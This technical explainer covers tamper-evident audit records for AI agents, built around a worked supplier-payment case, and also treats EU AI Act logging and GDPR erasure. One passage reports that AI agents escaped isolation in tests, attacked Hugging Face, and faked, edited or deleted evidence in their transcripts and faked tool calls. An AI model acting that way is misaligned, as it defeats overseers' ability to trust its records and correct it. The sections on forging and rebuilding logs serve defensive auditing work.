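versions        extractor 4.2; splitter 1.9, size 1600, overlap 480
can edit        legal team, document store administrators

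ITEM 2          supplier row
source          supplier database, row S-104, version 17
digests         row b83d…, context 1f77…
offset          column account_number
times           valid from 1 March 2026, saved 2 March 16:05,
                read 3 March 14:31:01
versions        database 15.2, row written in JCS form
can edit        supplier-data clerks, database administrators
saved by        user 12

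ITEM 3          summary
source          14 documents on S-104, list in payload 5528
digests         summary 62aa…, context c09f…
offset          whole text
times           written 3 March 02:00, read 14:31:02
versions        nightly job 2.6, model S 2026-01, instructions 8e14…
can edit        nightly job, document store administrators

ITEM 4          risk score
source          risk service, response 77120
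digests         response d5b6…, context 40c8…
offset          field "score"
times           received and read 3 March 14:31:03
versions        unknown, the service does not supply them
can edit        risk service

CHOICE
prompt          digest 93e7…, full text in payload 5531
model           model L, version 2026-02-10, temperature 0
tool calls      1 search_documents("payment terms", S-104) → item 1
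                2 get_supplier(S-104) → item 2
                3 get_summary(S-104) → item 3
                4 get_risk(S-104) → item 4
                5 pay(55120846, GBP 18400, instant)
                  sent 14:31:05 → accepted
policy checks   payment limit, version 3: passed
                new bank account, version 7: not run
approvals       none
delegation      company → accounts payable → payment agent,
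                invoices up to GBP 25000
code            agent 5.3 (7f02…), tools 2.2 (ab91…)
explanation     payload 5532, cites item 1 (declared link)

PROTECTION
previous record digest 2d4c…
signature       gateway key
time token      added afterwards, 3 March 14:31:06
```

A payload is the full content of a prompt, document or result, and the company keeps it in a separate store. The record has no "depend on" links because those come from tests that a reviewer runs later.

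The reviewer can see from the record that the account number in the fifth tool call matches version 17 of the row, which user 12 saved the day before. Company policy requires a second person to approve any new bank account, but the software never ran that check, and the record lists the approval as "None". This means only that no approval passed through the gateway. If a manager approved the payment by phone, the record wouldn't show it.

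### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Without an approvals field, the reviewer couldn't check the rule about new bank accounts for this payment or any other.

Nian and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes of checking a rule against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. They state as a general result that the outcome is always "undecidable" if a field the rule requires is missing from every recorded step that could help decide it. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help, so a company could store a million database queries and still be unable to check its approval rule.

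They call this "not a deep result", and it does follow almost directly from what "required" means. It is useful mainly as a design check. Before the agent goes live, the company can list the fields needed to check each of its rules and see whether the recorder stores them. Evidence from outside the record, such as an email from the approver, may still settle a particular case.

The result covers only structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", which software can check mechanically. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgement about content, so adding a field won't necessarily make it decidable.

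An empty field also has to look different from a missing one. Nian and colleagues point out that if a record has no approval step, it could mean that nobody asked for approval or that the recorder failed to capture the step. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary. In the payment record, the entries "none" and "not run" serve a similar purpose.

### Five dimensions of auditability

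Nian and colleagues turn the five questions an auditor must settle into five dimensions, each with its own measures.

| Dimension | Main measure | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of required fields for each | The log shows a database query but not the row it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the record, including retries and approvals | The log omits a first attempt that a policy check blocked |
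| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide | The record has no approvals field |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | The log names the agent but not who delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from none to signed records | An administrator can edit the log unnoticed |

A system counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on every dimension, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. The paper doesn't specify the thresholds. For payments, a company might reasonably require a record of every transfer but accept gaps for document searches that found nothing useful.

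One estimate of how far public agent software falls short comes from a security scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

These findings are security weaknesses, and the paper uses them as indirect evidence about auditability. An agent with unprotected tools may well produce untrustworthy records, but the scan didn't measure which fields the six projects record. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The scanner and the other tools the paper relies on come from the same research group as the paper.

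One of those tools, Aegis, adds little delay to an agent's work. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, searches the arguments for signs of risk, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record. In 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, the payment agent's five calls would take about 40 milliseconds longer in total, while a single response from a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds.

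The 8.3 milliseconds cover intercepting the call and checking it against the rules, so they don't show how long recording alone would take. In a separate test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the program that made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

### Searching fields and searching text

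Separate fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in synthetic agent logs and searching for the relevant events, both as text in a plain JSON log and by field in their structured records. For each search they calculated precision, the share of results that were correct.

| Search | Plain log | Structured records |
|---|---|---|
| The policy check on a destructive command | 0.013 (1 of 79) | 1.0 |
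| Whether another agent had delegated the action | 0.077 (1 of 13) | 1.0 |
| Which event involved the staging environment | 0.5 (1 of 2) | 1.0 |

The text search for policy checks returned all 79 events that contained a search term, and only one was relevant. The field search matched one rule by name. For the delegation question, the structured record also contained a pointer to the event that had started the delegation, so the search could follow the pointer back. The plain log had no such pointers, and text search couldn't reconstruct the full chain of events.

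The comparison somewhat favors the structured records, because the researchers designed both the incidents and the questions, and the baseline was a plain JSON log rather than a mature audit system. They acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from the search method. An experienced reviewer would probably filter a JSON log by field where suitable fields existed. The result supports recording pointers and rule names more strongly than it supports the exact size of the gap.

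The structured records took 476 bytes per event, compared with 272 for the plain log. Neither figure includes much real content. A long prompt can be hundreds of kilobytes, so payloads will probably take up most of the storage.

### What three existing formats omit

A company can use an existing format, but these formats record little about sources. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is the closest fit for the payment case. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, has not adopted version 01, an individual draft from August 2026.

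The draft has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the digest of the previous record. Optional fields cover the model, digests of the input and output, and any human override. Version 01 added a mandatory field for whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, a record must precede every payment, because a record written only afterwards can't prove that a check took place before the payment.

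Sharif's worked example is a payment agent that transfers £500. Its six records show a sanctions check, a decision to approve with a confidence of 0.97, and the transfer. None of them shows where the agent got the payee's account number. The transfer's arguments appear only as a digest, so a reviewer would need a separate store even to see which account received the money. The format can prove that an input hasn't changed, but it has no field for the input's source document or where in that document the input appeared.

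OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to monitor software, has the span as its basic unit. A span describes one operation, such as a call to a model. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of the standard's conventions for generative AI introduced fields for the full system instructions, input messages and output messages. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval.

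The retrieval field is the natural place for source information, but OpenTelemetry's sample entry contains only an ID and a relevance score for each document:

```
{ "id": "doc_123", "score": 0.95 }
```

If the company later replaced the contract but kept its ID, this entry would point to the wrong text. The field accepts any type of value, so a developer could add a digest, a version and an offset, though other companies' tools might not support them. The conventions may also change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives their status as "Development", and the project has since moved them to a separate repository.

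*Audit trails for accountability in large language models* (Ojewale and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third format. According to Nian and colleagues, it covers a model's life from training to monitoring, with events such as the start of fine-tuning and the end of deployment. It records the person or system responsible for each event and protects the records with a hash chain. It doesn't cover an agent's tool calls, so it has no event for reading the supplier's row.

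| | Sharif | OpenTelemetry | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | An agent's action | A software operation | An event in a model's life |
| Prompts and responses | Digests | Full text | Outside its scope |
| Source of each item | No field | ID and score in the sample | Outside its scope |
| Offset in the source | No field | None in the sample | Outside its scope |
| Protection against edits | Hash chain, optional signatures | Left to the operator | Hash chain |

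The formats can work together. The payment company could use OpenTelemetry to collect prompts and tool results, add its own fields for sources, and store a digest of each finished record in a chain like Sharif's.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides on loans to individuals would be.

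The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to the full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, providers have to work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures, offsets or any other way to protect or locate data.

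*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This goes further than the wording of Article 12 but fits its purpose of identifying risks. Some of those failures would be hard to find in a log that omits approvals.

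Article 19, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with their other regulatory documents. Under Article 26(6), deployers (the organisations that use the systems) also keep logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*. Six months may be too short for an audit. If an annual review in December found the false payment of 3 March, the company could already have lawfully deleted the record.

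These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

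Sharif's draft appeared after this change but still gives the old starting date of August 2026. It also claims that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but Article 12 has no such requirement.

The delay occurred partly because the supporting standards weren't ready. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes its scope as common capabilities and requirements for logging events. The related European standard is EN 18229-1. The British standards body BSI issued a draft of it in May 2026 (*BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

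Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor EN 18229-1 was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, and EN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. A company that builds a recorder now should therefore expect to adjust its field names later.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

A record that nobody can change can conflict with data protection law. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. The payment record could contain such data, because the supplier may be self-employed and "user 12" is an employee. But if the company deletes an entry from a hash chain, the next entry still contains the deleted entry's digest, and the chain fails verification.

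Sharif's draft handles this with a tombstone, an entry that replaces the deleted one. The tombstone keeps the original ID, time and links, gives the reason for deletion, and stores the original entry's digest so that the next entry still matches. But an administrator who wanted to hide the payment could replace its record with a tombstone that cites the GDPR. The old signature covers the deleted content, so it doesn't show who ordered the deletion. Requiring a new signature from the company's data protection officer would make such abuse harder.

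Storing payloads separately avoids most deletions from the chain. The log then holds only digests and basic details such as the time and the tool's name, as in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system. The company can delete a payload and the salt for its digest without changing the log.

Deleting every copy of a payload is difficult, because backups may contain it as well. If the company encrypts each payload, it can destroy the key instead, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. This only works if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive their keys in two steps, where an epoch is a batch of events and HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another:

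```
epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch ID)
event key = HKDF(epoch key, event ID)
```

Destroying an event key achieves nothing while the epoch key exists, because anyone with the epoch key can recompute the event key. The researchers therefore say that the company must destroy or replace the epoch key material. But anyone with the master secret can use their formula to recompute the epoch key, so the company would have to destroy that secret too. Before doing so, it would have to re-encrypt every payload it wanted to keep, using new keys. Giving each payload its own random key is simpler. This requires more key storage, but the company can destroy one key without affecting other payloads.

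Whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure is disputed. Some argue that it does because nobody can read the data any more, but the encrypted data still exists, and someone may have kept a copy of the key or may later break the encryption. The log can also identify a person without the payload. An entry showing that user 12 edited row S-104 at 16:05 on 2 March is information about an employee, even if the row's contents are unreadable. Sharif describes tombstones as compatible with Article 17. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious about destroying keys and say the legal effect depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

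The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs to establish or defend a legal claim. The payment company should therefore check for open disputes before it destroys a key. If it destroyed the key to the supplier row's payload while the supplier was still asking for its money, the log would show that the agent had read version 17, but no one could read that version's account number from the snapshot.

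## How the record is protected against alteration

The payment record ends with three protections: the digest of the previous record, a signature and a time token. Suppose an employee who can edit the log wants to hide that the software never ran the check on the new bank account. The employee only needs to change "not run" to "passed". Whether a reviewer can notice the change depends on which protections the log has and who controls them.

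### A chain of three events

A hash chain links log entries by including the digest of each one in the next. For three events from the payment, it looks like this:

```
event 1   get_supplier(S-104) → account 55120846
event 2   new bank account check: not run
event 3   pay(55120846, GBP 18400)

d1 = H(64 zeros ‖ event 1)
d2 = H(d1 ‖ event 2)
d3 = H(d2 ‖ event 3)
```

*halo-record*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, follows this pattern. It writes each record in JCS form, including the previous record's digest, and hashes the result with SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so it holds 64 zeros in place of that digest.

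To check a chain, software recomputes every digest and confirms that each entry holds the digest of the one before it. Many chains also number their entries. Each simple change then leaves a trace:

| Change | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Edit event 2 to "passed" | The event no longer matches d2. If the employee replaces d2 too, event 3 still holds the old one. |
| Delete event 2 | Event 3 holds d2, but the entry before it has d1. |
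| Insert a false approval after event 2 | The new entry can correctly hold d2, but event 3 holds d2 as well and should hold the new entry's digest. |
| Swap events 2 and 3 | Event 3 holds d2 but now comes straight after event 1. |

Nakrani (2026) measured how long it takes to record and check such a chain in AuditWeave, a small Python library that logs retrievals, data transformations, model outputs and human approvals together. Recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding a plain entry to a list. This is 93 times slower but still negligible next to a model call. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

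Nakrani then edited, deleted, inserted and reordered events, in 500 random trials of each kind, and the check caught all 2,000 changes. As Nakrani notes, this follows from the construction. Editing an event changes its digest unless there is a SHA-256 collision, and moving one puts it next to the wrong neighbour. The trials therefore tested the code and couldn't have exposed a weakness in the method. They also didn't cover a forger who repairs the whole chain afterwards.

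### What a bare chain misses

Anyone who can write to the log file can make that repair, and AuditWeave doesn't defend against it. The employee changes event 2, calculates a new d2, puts it into event 3 and calculates a new d3, which makes the chain valid again. Rebuilding 100,000 events would take about four seconds at the speed Nakrani measured for the longest log, 38.9 microseconds per event.

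Someone could delete the last event without rebuilding the chain, and a check of the links would miss it, because no later entry holds that event's digest. In a three-event chain, deleting event 3 leaves events 1 and 2, which still form a valid chain. Nakrani's check caught all 500 deletions, so either none of them removed the last event or the library checks something besides the links.

A chain also can't stop a company from keeping two logs. The company could show its insurer a version in which event 2 reads "passed", so that the policy covers the loss. It could show the firm that built the software a version in which event 2 reads "not run", and claim damages. Both chains would be valid, and neither the insurer nor the firm could discover the other version by checking its own. Security researchers call this equivocation, or a fork.

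### Signing the log and erasing old keys

A signature on d3 covers all three events, because d3 depends on all of them. A database administrator without the gateway's key could rebuild the chain but couldn't sign the new d3. The company has the key, however, so it can rebuild the chain and sign it, as could an intruder who stole the key. The documentation for *cMCP*, a gateway for agents' tool calls, warns that anyone with a software signing key can reconstruct a valid audit chain afterwards.

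In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, showed how to protect old entries even if an intruder takes over the logging machine and finds all its keys. The machine uses a new key for every entry and erases the old one. Without the encryption that their scheme also includes, entry number j works like this:

```
d(j)     = H(d(j−1) ‖ entry j)
tag(j)   = HMAC(key j, d(j))
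key j+1  = H("Increment Hash" ‖ key j)
erase key j
```

A trusted party, such as an outside auditor, keeps a copy of the starting key and can use it to calculate every later key and check every tag.

Suppose the payment is entry 32, and an intruder takes over the gateway that evening, after entry 50. The intruder finds key 51 but can't work back to key 32, because that would mean reversing the hash. The intruder can delete entries 32 to 50 but can't replace entry 32 or write the closing entry that a properly finished log needs. If the intruder deletes those entries, the auditor will collect a log that stops at entry 31 without a closing entry. Cryptographers call this protection of past entries forward integrity.

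The scheme works only if the machine erases its keys, and a backup of its memory might contain an old one. Whoever holds the starting key can also forge the whole log, so the company shouldn't hold it if the company itself may come under suspicion. A later version by Jason Holt uses digital signatures, so an auditor can check the log without being able to forge it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey called this version far more practical.

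Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it writes. They add that cryptography can detect a deletion but can't prevent one. Prevention requires hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a printer. A machine with a fast and reliable connection to a trusted one can send each entry there immediately and doesn't need their scheme.

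### Proving that a log only grew

Checking a hash chain means reading all of it, which is a problem for very large logs. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach) estimates that proving one event belongs to a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes, using a Merkle tree over the log's entries like the one over the contract's chunks.

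The tree gets a new root as the log grows. An auditor who holds an old root wants to know that the old events are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had three events, A to C, when the auditor received the old root, and now has seven, A to G. In the tree used for public logs of website certificates, and leaving out its extra bytes, the company can prove this with four digests:

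```
old root = H(AB ‖ C)
new root = H(ABCD ‖ EFG)
proof    = AB, C, D, EFG
```

The auditor then does the following:

1. Combine AB with C and compare the result with the old root.
2. Combine C with D to get CD, then AB with CD to get ABCD.
3. Combine ABCD with EFG and compare the result with the new root.

Both calculations use the same AB and C. If both roots match, the new log starts with the same three events as the old one. If the company had changed event B in the meantime, it couldn't find digests that fit both roots.

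Somebody has to ask for these proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that the operator can safely change an event if it knows nobody will check it. Their design assumes at least one honest auditor, and it requires auditors to exchange the signed roots they receive or the company to publish them. In the example with two logs, the insurer and the software firm would find that they hold different roots for the same number of events. Both roots would carry the company's signature, which would be strong evidence against the company.

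Without outside auditors, a tree has the same weakness as a chain. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a Merkle log for agents that run on people's own computers. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 digests, or 448 bytes. The agents run without special privileges and can't alter past entries. But an administrator with full control of the computer can stop the recorder, change the stored data and rebuild the tree, and outsiders don't yet compare the system's roots.

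### Conversations that branch

Chains and append-only logs are designed for a single sequence of events, but chats with a language model often branch. Suppose a clerk asked a chatbot whether a supplier's new bank details looked genuine, didn't like the answer and had the chatbot generate another. The question now has two answers, and the clerk can continue from either.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores each question and answer as one entry that includes the digest of the entry it continues from, so each branch of the conversation is its own hash chain. A Merkle tree combines the ends of all the branches into one root for the conversation, and another tree combines the conversations into one root for the account. The user and the chatbot's provider both sign the account root.

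The clerk's second answer therefore appears as an ordinary branch under the same root. In a fork, by contrast, the provider shows incompatible account roots to two of the clerk's devices, which can detect this by exchanging signed roots. If the clerk deletes the conversation, the system replaces its root with a marker that includes the old root's digest, so the account still shows that a conversation existed. For 21 kilobytes of text, the digests and signatures increase storage by 0.9%. However, the system requires the provider to take part, because a company can't add the provider's signatures on its own.

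### Lodging digests outside the company

An anchor protects against an operator that rebuilds and re-signs the whole log. Agent Flight Recorder, the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and an anchor on a public blockchain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root M(t) and links it to the previous batch:

```
R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))
```

The recorder then publishes R(t) on the blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous batch. The events stay with the company. If the company later deletes an entire batch, the next batch's pointer won't match.

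To see which layer catches which kind of tampering, the researchers altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two:

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes at one of the ten positions, the last event. The Merkle layer caught them because the recorder had already stored that event's digest as a leaf. But the test's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so the last event belonged to a finished tree. In a live log, up to 99 recent events may not yet be in a finished tree, and the newest of them is as exposed as it would be with the chain alone.

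Both versions of a forked log were valid, so the researchers could detect the fork only by comparing the log with the published roots. The percentages come from single runs with chosen positions, so they show what each layer can detect but not how often a real forger would succeed.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging. It therefore adds about 27 microseconds; the paper's figure of about 48 is the total. Roughly one event in a hundred took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to build a tree and sign a blockchain transaction.

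The cost of anchoring depends mainly on the blockchain and the size of the batches. These are the estimates for 100,000 events, where a layer-2 network is a cheaper system that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk:

| Events per batch | Time before anchoring, at one event per second | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
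| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, so real prices will differ. Until the recorder publishes a batch, an intruder can rewrite the events in it without contradicting an anchor. A payment agent that handles a few invoices an hour might take most of a day to fill a batch of 100, so the company should also publish at fixed times. A dishonest operator could still delay publication, and an outsider would have to watch for gaps.

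### Choosing an anchor

Bindschaedler and colleagues also compare their blockchain anchor with cheaper ones:

| Anchor | Whom or what the reviewer must trust | What the parties must agree on in advance | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Whose key to accept | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Low |
| Time-stamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
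| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running and its entries stay final | Nothing | Medium |

The researchers argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when two organisations have a dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on write-once storage. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. The researchers tested only their own design, so this comparison rests on an analysis of trust.

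The entry "Nothing" in the table is slightly too favorable, because the supplier has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company. Otherwise, the company could anchor two logs from two accounts and later reveal only one. The researchers suggest that each operator publish its account in a signed document. In the payment case, an RFC 3161 timestamp token from a well-known authority would probably satisfy the supplier, the bank and the insurer.

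### Events that are missing or false

All these methods protect entries only once the recorder has written them. If the recorder fails to capture a payment the agent made, the chain still has no gap, the tree is complete and the anchor matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

A recorder can also write a false entry. Brömme warns that a compromised system could suppress what happened and anchor a harmless substitute. For example, the software could pay account 55120846 and record a payment to 20481937. The anchor would protect the false entry just as it would a true one.

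In 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Brömme, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts, and had faked tool calls in a few limited demonstrations. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security (*Halo-record*) that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the attacking agent's logs.

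Recording at the gateway makes omissions harder. If only the gateway has the password for the company's bank account, the agent can't pay anyone without going through the gateway. This assumes that the agent has no other route, such as a forgotten password in a configuration file, and that the operator hasn't changed the gateway. *cMCP*, for instance, has a "silent" setting that evaluates calls against the rules but neither blocks nor logs any of them.

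### Receipts and outside counts

The bank has its own record of the payment, which the company can't edit. A reviewer who compares the bank statement with the log will notice a transfer without an entry, or an entry with a different account number. The evidence is stronger if the bank signs a receipt stating the account, amount and time.

Such a receipt can also protect the earlier log. Schneier and Kelsey describe how machines can exchange the current digests of their logs, so that if a forger changes one log, it no longer matches the digests in the others. If the payment gateway sent its newest digest with each payment order and the bank included it in the receipt, the receipt would serve as an anchor. Zhou (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents, with a ledger of signed, hash-linked records of their interactions with each other.

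Receipts cover only what the other party saw. The bank can confirm where the money went but doesn't know which supplier row the agent read. The company runs the supplier database, so a receipt from that database would add little independent evidence. The other party might also lose its records or collude with the company.

*halo-record* uses a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of records in the log and the digest of the newest one. The witness never sees what the records contain. Suppose it stored the number 4,218 and a digest at 15:00 on 3 March. If the company later deletes the payment and rebuilds the chain, the digest of record 4,218 will no longer match the one the witness stored.

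The witness can only partly prove completeness, although the project's documentation presents it as the way to do so. The count includes only records that existed when the witness received it, so it can't reveal a payment that the recorder never logged or one that the company removed at 14:45. More frequent counts give the company less time to remove records, but they don't reveal unlogged payments. The witness must also be independent. According to Help Net Security, Kuan plans to fund the project by offering a hosted witness service, which customers would have to trust.

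### Hardware that vouches for the recorder

A reviewer can trust the gateway's log more if the company can prove that it ran an unmodified gateway. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or change. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the software loaded there and signs a statement containing the hash. Anyone can check the signature using the chip maker's published keys.

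In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would oversee TRACE, an open specification for records of this kind. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and the security company OPAQUE developed it. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* holds the measurement, a digest of the rules the gateway enforced, a digest of the list of tool calls, the number of calls, and a link to an entry in a public log. For the payment, a reviewer could use it as follows:

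1. Check the signatures, including the processor's, against the chip maker's keys.
2. Compare the measurement with that of the published gateway software. A version altered to skip certain payments would have a different one.
3. Compare the digest of the rules with the digest of the rules the company approved.
4. Hash the stored list of tool calls, compare the result with the record, and check that the number of calls is right.

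The check on the rules could show whether the gateway had loaded the rule on new bank accounts, but not whether the rule was well designed.

In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026), who works for OPAQUE, which contributed TRACE, is open about the limits of this evidence. The reviewer has to trust the chip maker, its firmware and the measured software. The design also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems. A company that runs the gateway on its own servers has physical access to them, so attestation is weaker evidence against the operator than it first appears. Renting the hardware from a cloud provider would make the attack harder, as long as the provider doesn't help.

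Another weakness is that the processor measures the gateway when it starts, so an intruder who exploits a flaw an hour later doesn't change the measurement. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation during operation as "largely undefined". By default, *cMCP*, which produces TRACE records, accepts an attestation for 24 hours. It also falls back to ordinary software if it finds no suitable hardware, so the reviewer has to check which platform the record lists.

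The attestation covers the gateway but not yet the tools behind it. At 14:31:01, the gateway received version 17 of the supplier's row and passed it to the agent. An attested log could show that the row contained account number 55120846 when it arrived, but not whether the database had returned the row correctly or whether user 12 was authorized to change the number the day before.

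## Detecting tampering with ingested data

A digest can expose a change only if it predates the change. To check whether anyone altered the contract, the supplier's row or another ingested item, the reviewer therefore has to work out when the item could have been altered and which records already existed by then.

### Five points at which data can change

| When the change happens | Comparison that exposes it | Record that must already exist |
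|---|---|---|
| Before anyone takes a digest | The item against an independent source | A copy or signature that the forger couldn't reach |
| Between listing and download | The downloaded file against the publisher's manifest | A manifest with digests, made before the change |
| In transit | The received file against the sender's digest or signature | A signature, or a digest sent by another route |
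| In the company's store | The stored content against its ingestion digest | An ingestion digest that the person making the change can't edit |
| Between retrieval and the prompt | The string in the context against one rebuilt from the stored chunk | Digests of both, and the formatting rules the software used |

A manifest is a list, usually signed, of approved items and their digests. If a list contains only web addresses, a company that downloads a file from one of them can't tell whether somebody has replaced the file since the publisher listed it.

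Someone who can change a file in transit can also change a digest that travels with it, so the digest must be signed or sent by a separate route. An encrypted web connection detects such changes as they happen, but it leaves no record that a reviewer can check months later.

The recorder should hash each file as soon as it arrives. The supplier's letter entered the document store four minutes after the download. If the recorder first hashed the letter only then, someone could have changed it in those four minutes without causing a mismatch.

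Some systems check data just before the model uses it. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by Shukla and Joshi that attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved chunk. The system makes a claim only if all the chunks behind it pass verification, which blocks an altered chunk before it does harm. But the protocol relies on a single signer, and software could still shorten a chunk after the check.

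### The checking procedure

Suppose the supplier publishes its payment terms on its website, with a signed manifest. The company keeps the terms in its document store and a snapshot of the original file somewhere else. After checking that nobody has altered the provenance record itself, the reviewer makes three comparisons:

1. Hash the file in the document store and compare the result with the ingestion digest.
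2. Check the signature on the manifest for that version of the terms, and compare its digest with the ingestion digest.
3. Confirm that the snapshot matches the ingestion digest, then download the terms again and compare the new copy with the snapshot.

The combination of results suggests where the change happened:

| Store and ingestion digest | Ingestion digest and manifest | Snapshot and fresh copy | Likely explanation |
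|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Match | Nothing has changed since the supplier listed the file |
| Differ | Match | Match | The file changed in the company's store |
| Match | Differ | Match | The file on the website changed after listing and before download |
| Match | Differ | Differ | The file changed in transit, or the website had a false version for a while |
| Match | Match | Differ | The file on the website changed after the company downloaded it |

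A website can send different files to different visitors, so the reviewer should also download the terms from a network that has no connection to the company. Regular downloads help date a change. If the company fetches the terms every Monday and the copies from 23 February and 2 March differ, the change happened during that week. Weekly downloads would miss a false version that appeared on Tuesday and disappeared on Thursday.

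Most contracts arrive by email without a manifest, so the reviewer has to either skip the second comparison or ask the supplier for the digest of its copy. For a database row, the third comparison means running the query again. The current row, version 18, will differ from the snapshot of version 17, so the reviewer needs the row's history to interpret the mismatch.

### Damage, revision or tampering

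The digests differ completely whether a disk error flipped one bit or somebody rewrote the contract. To tell which happened, the reviewer needs both versions of the content and some information about how it changed.

| | Damage | Legitimate revision | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Unreadable characters or a missing end | A sensible edit, often with a new version number | A sensible edit to something valuable, such as an account number |
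| History | No edit in the log, and perhaps other damaged files on the same disk | A named editor and an approval | No approval, or an editor with no reason to make the change |
| Other copies | Backups are intact | The source confirms the new version | The source doesn't recognise the new version |

Version 17 of the supplier's row isn't damaged, because its account number is well formed and the database logged the edit by user 12. The row alone doesn't show whether the edit was a revision or tampering. A clerk deceived by a false letter would have made the same edit as a dishonest clerk. The reviewer has to ask the supplier whether it changed banks and user 12 why they made the edit.

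If the database requires editors to sign their changes, an unsigned change is suspicious, and a signed one at least identifies whose key to investigate.

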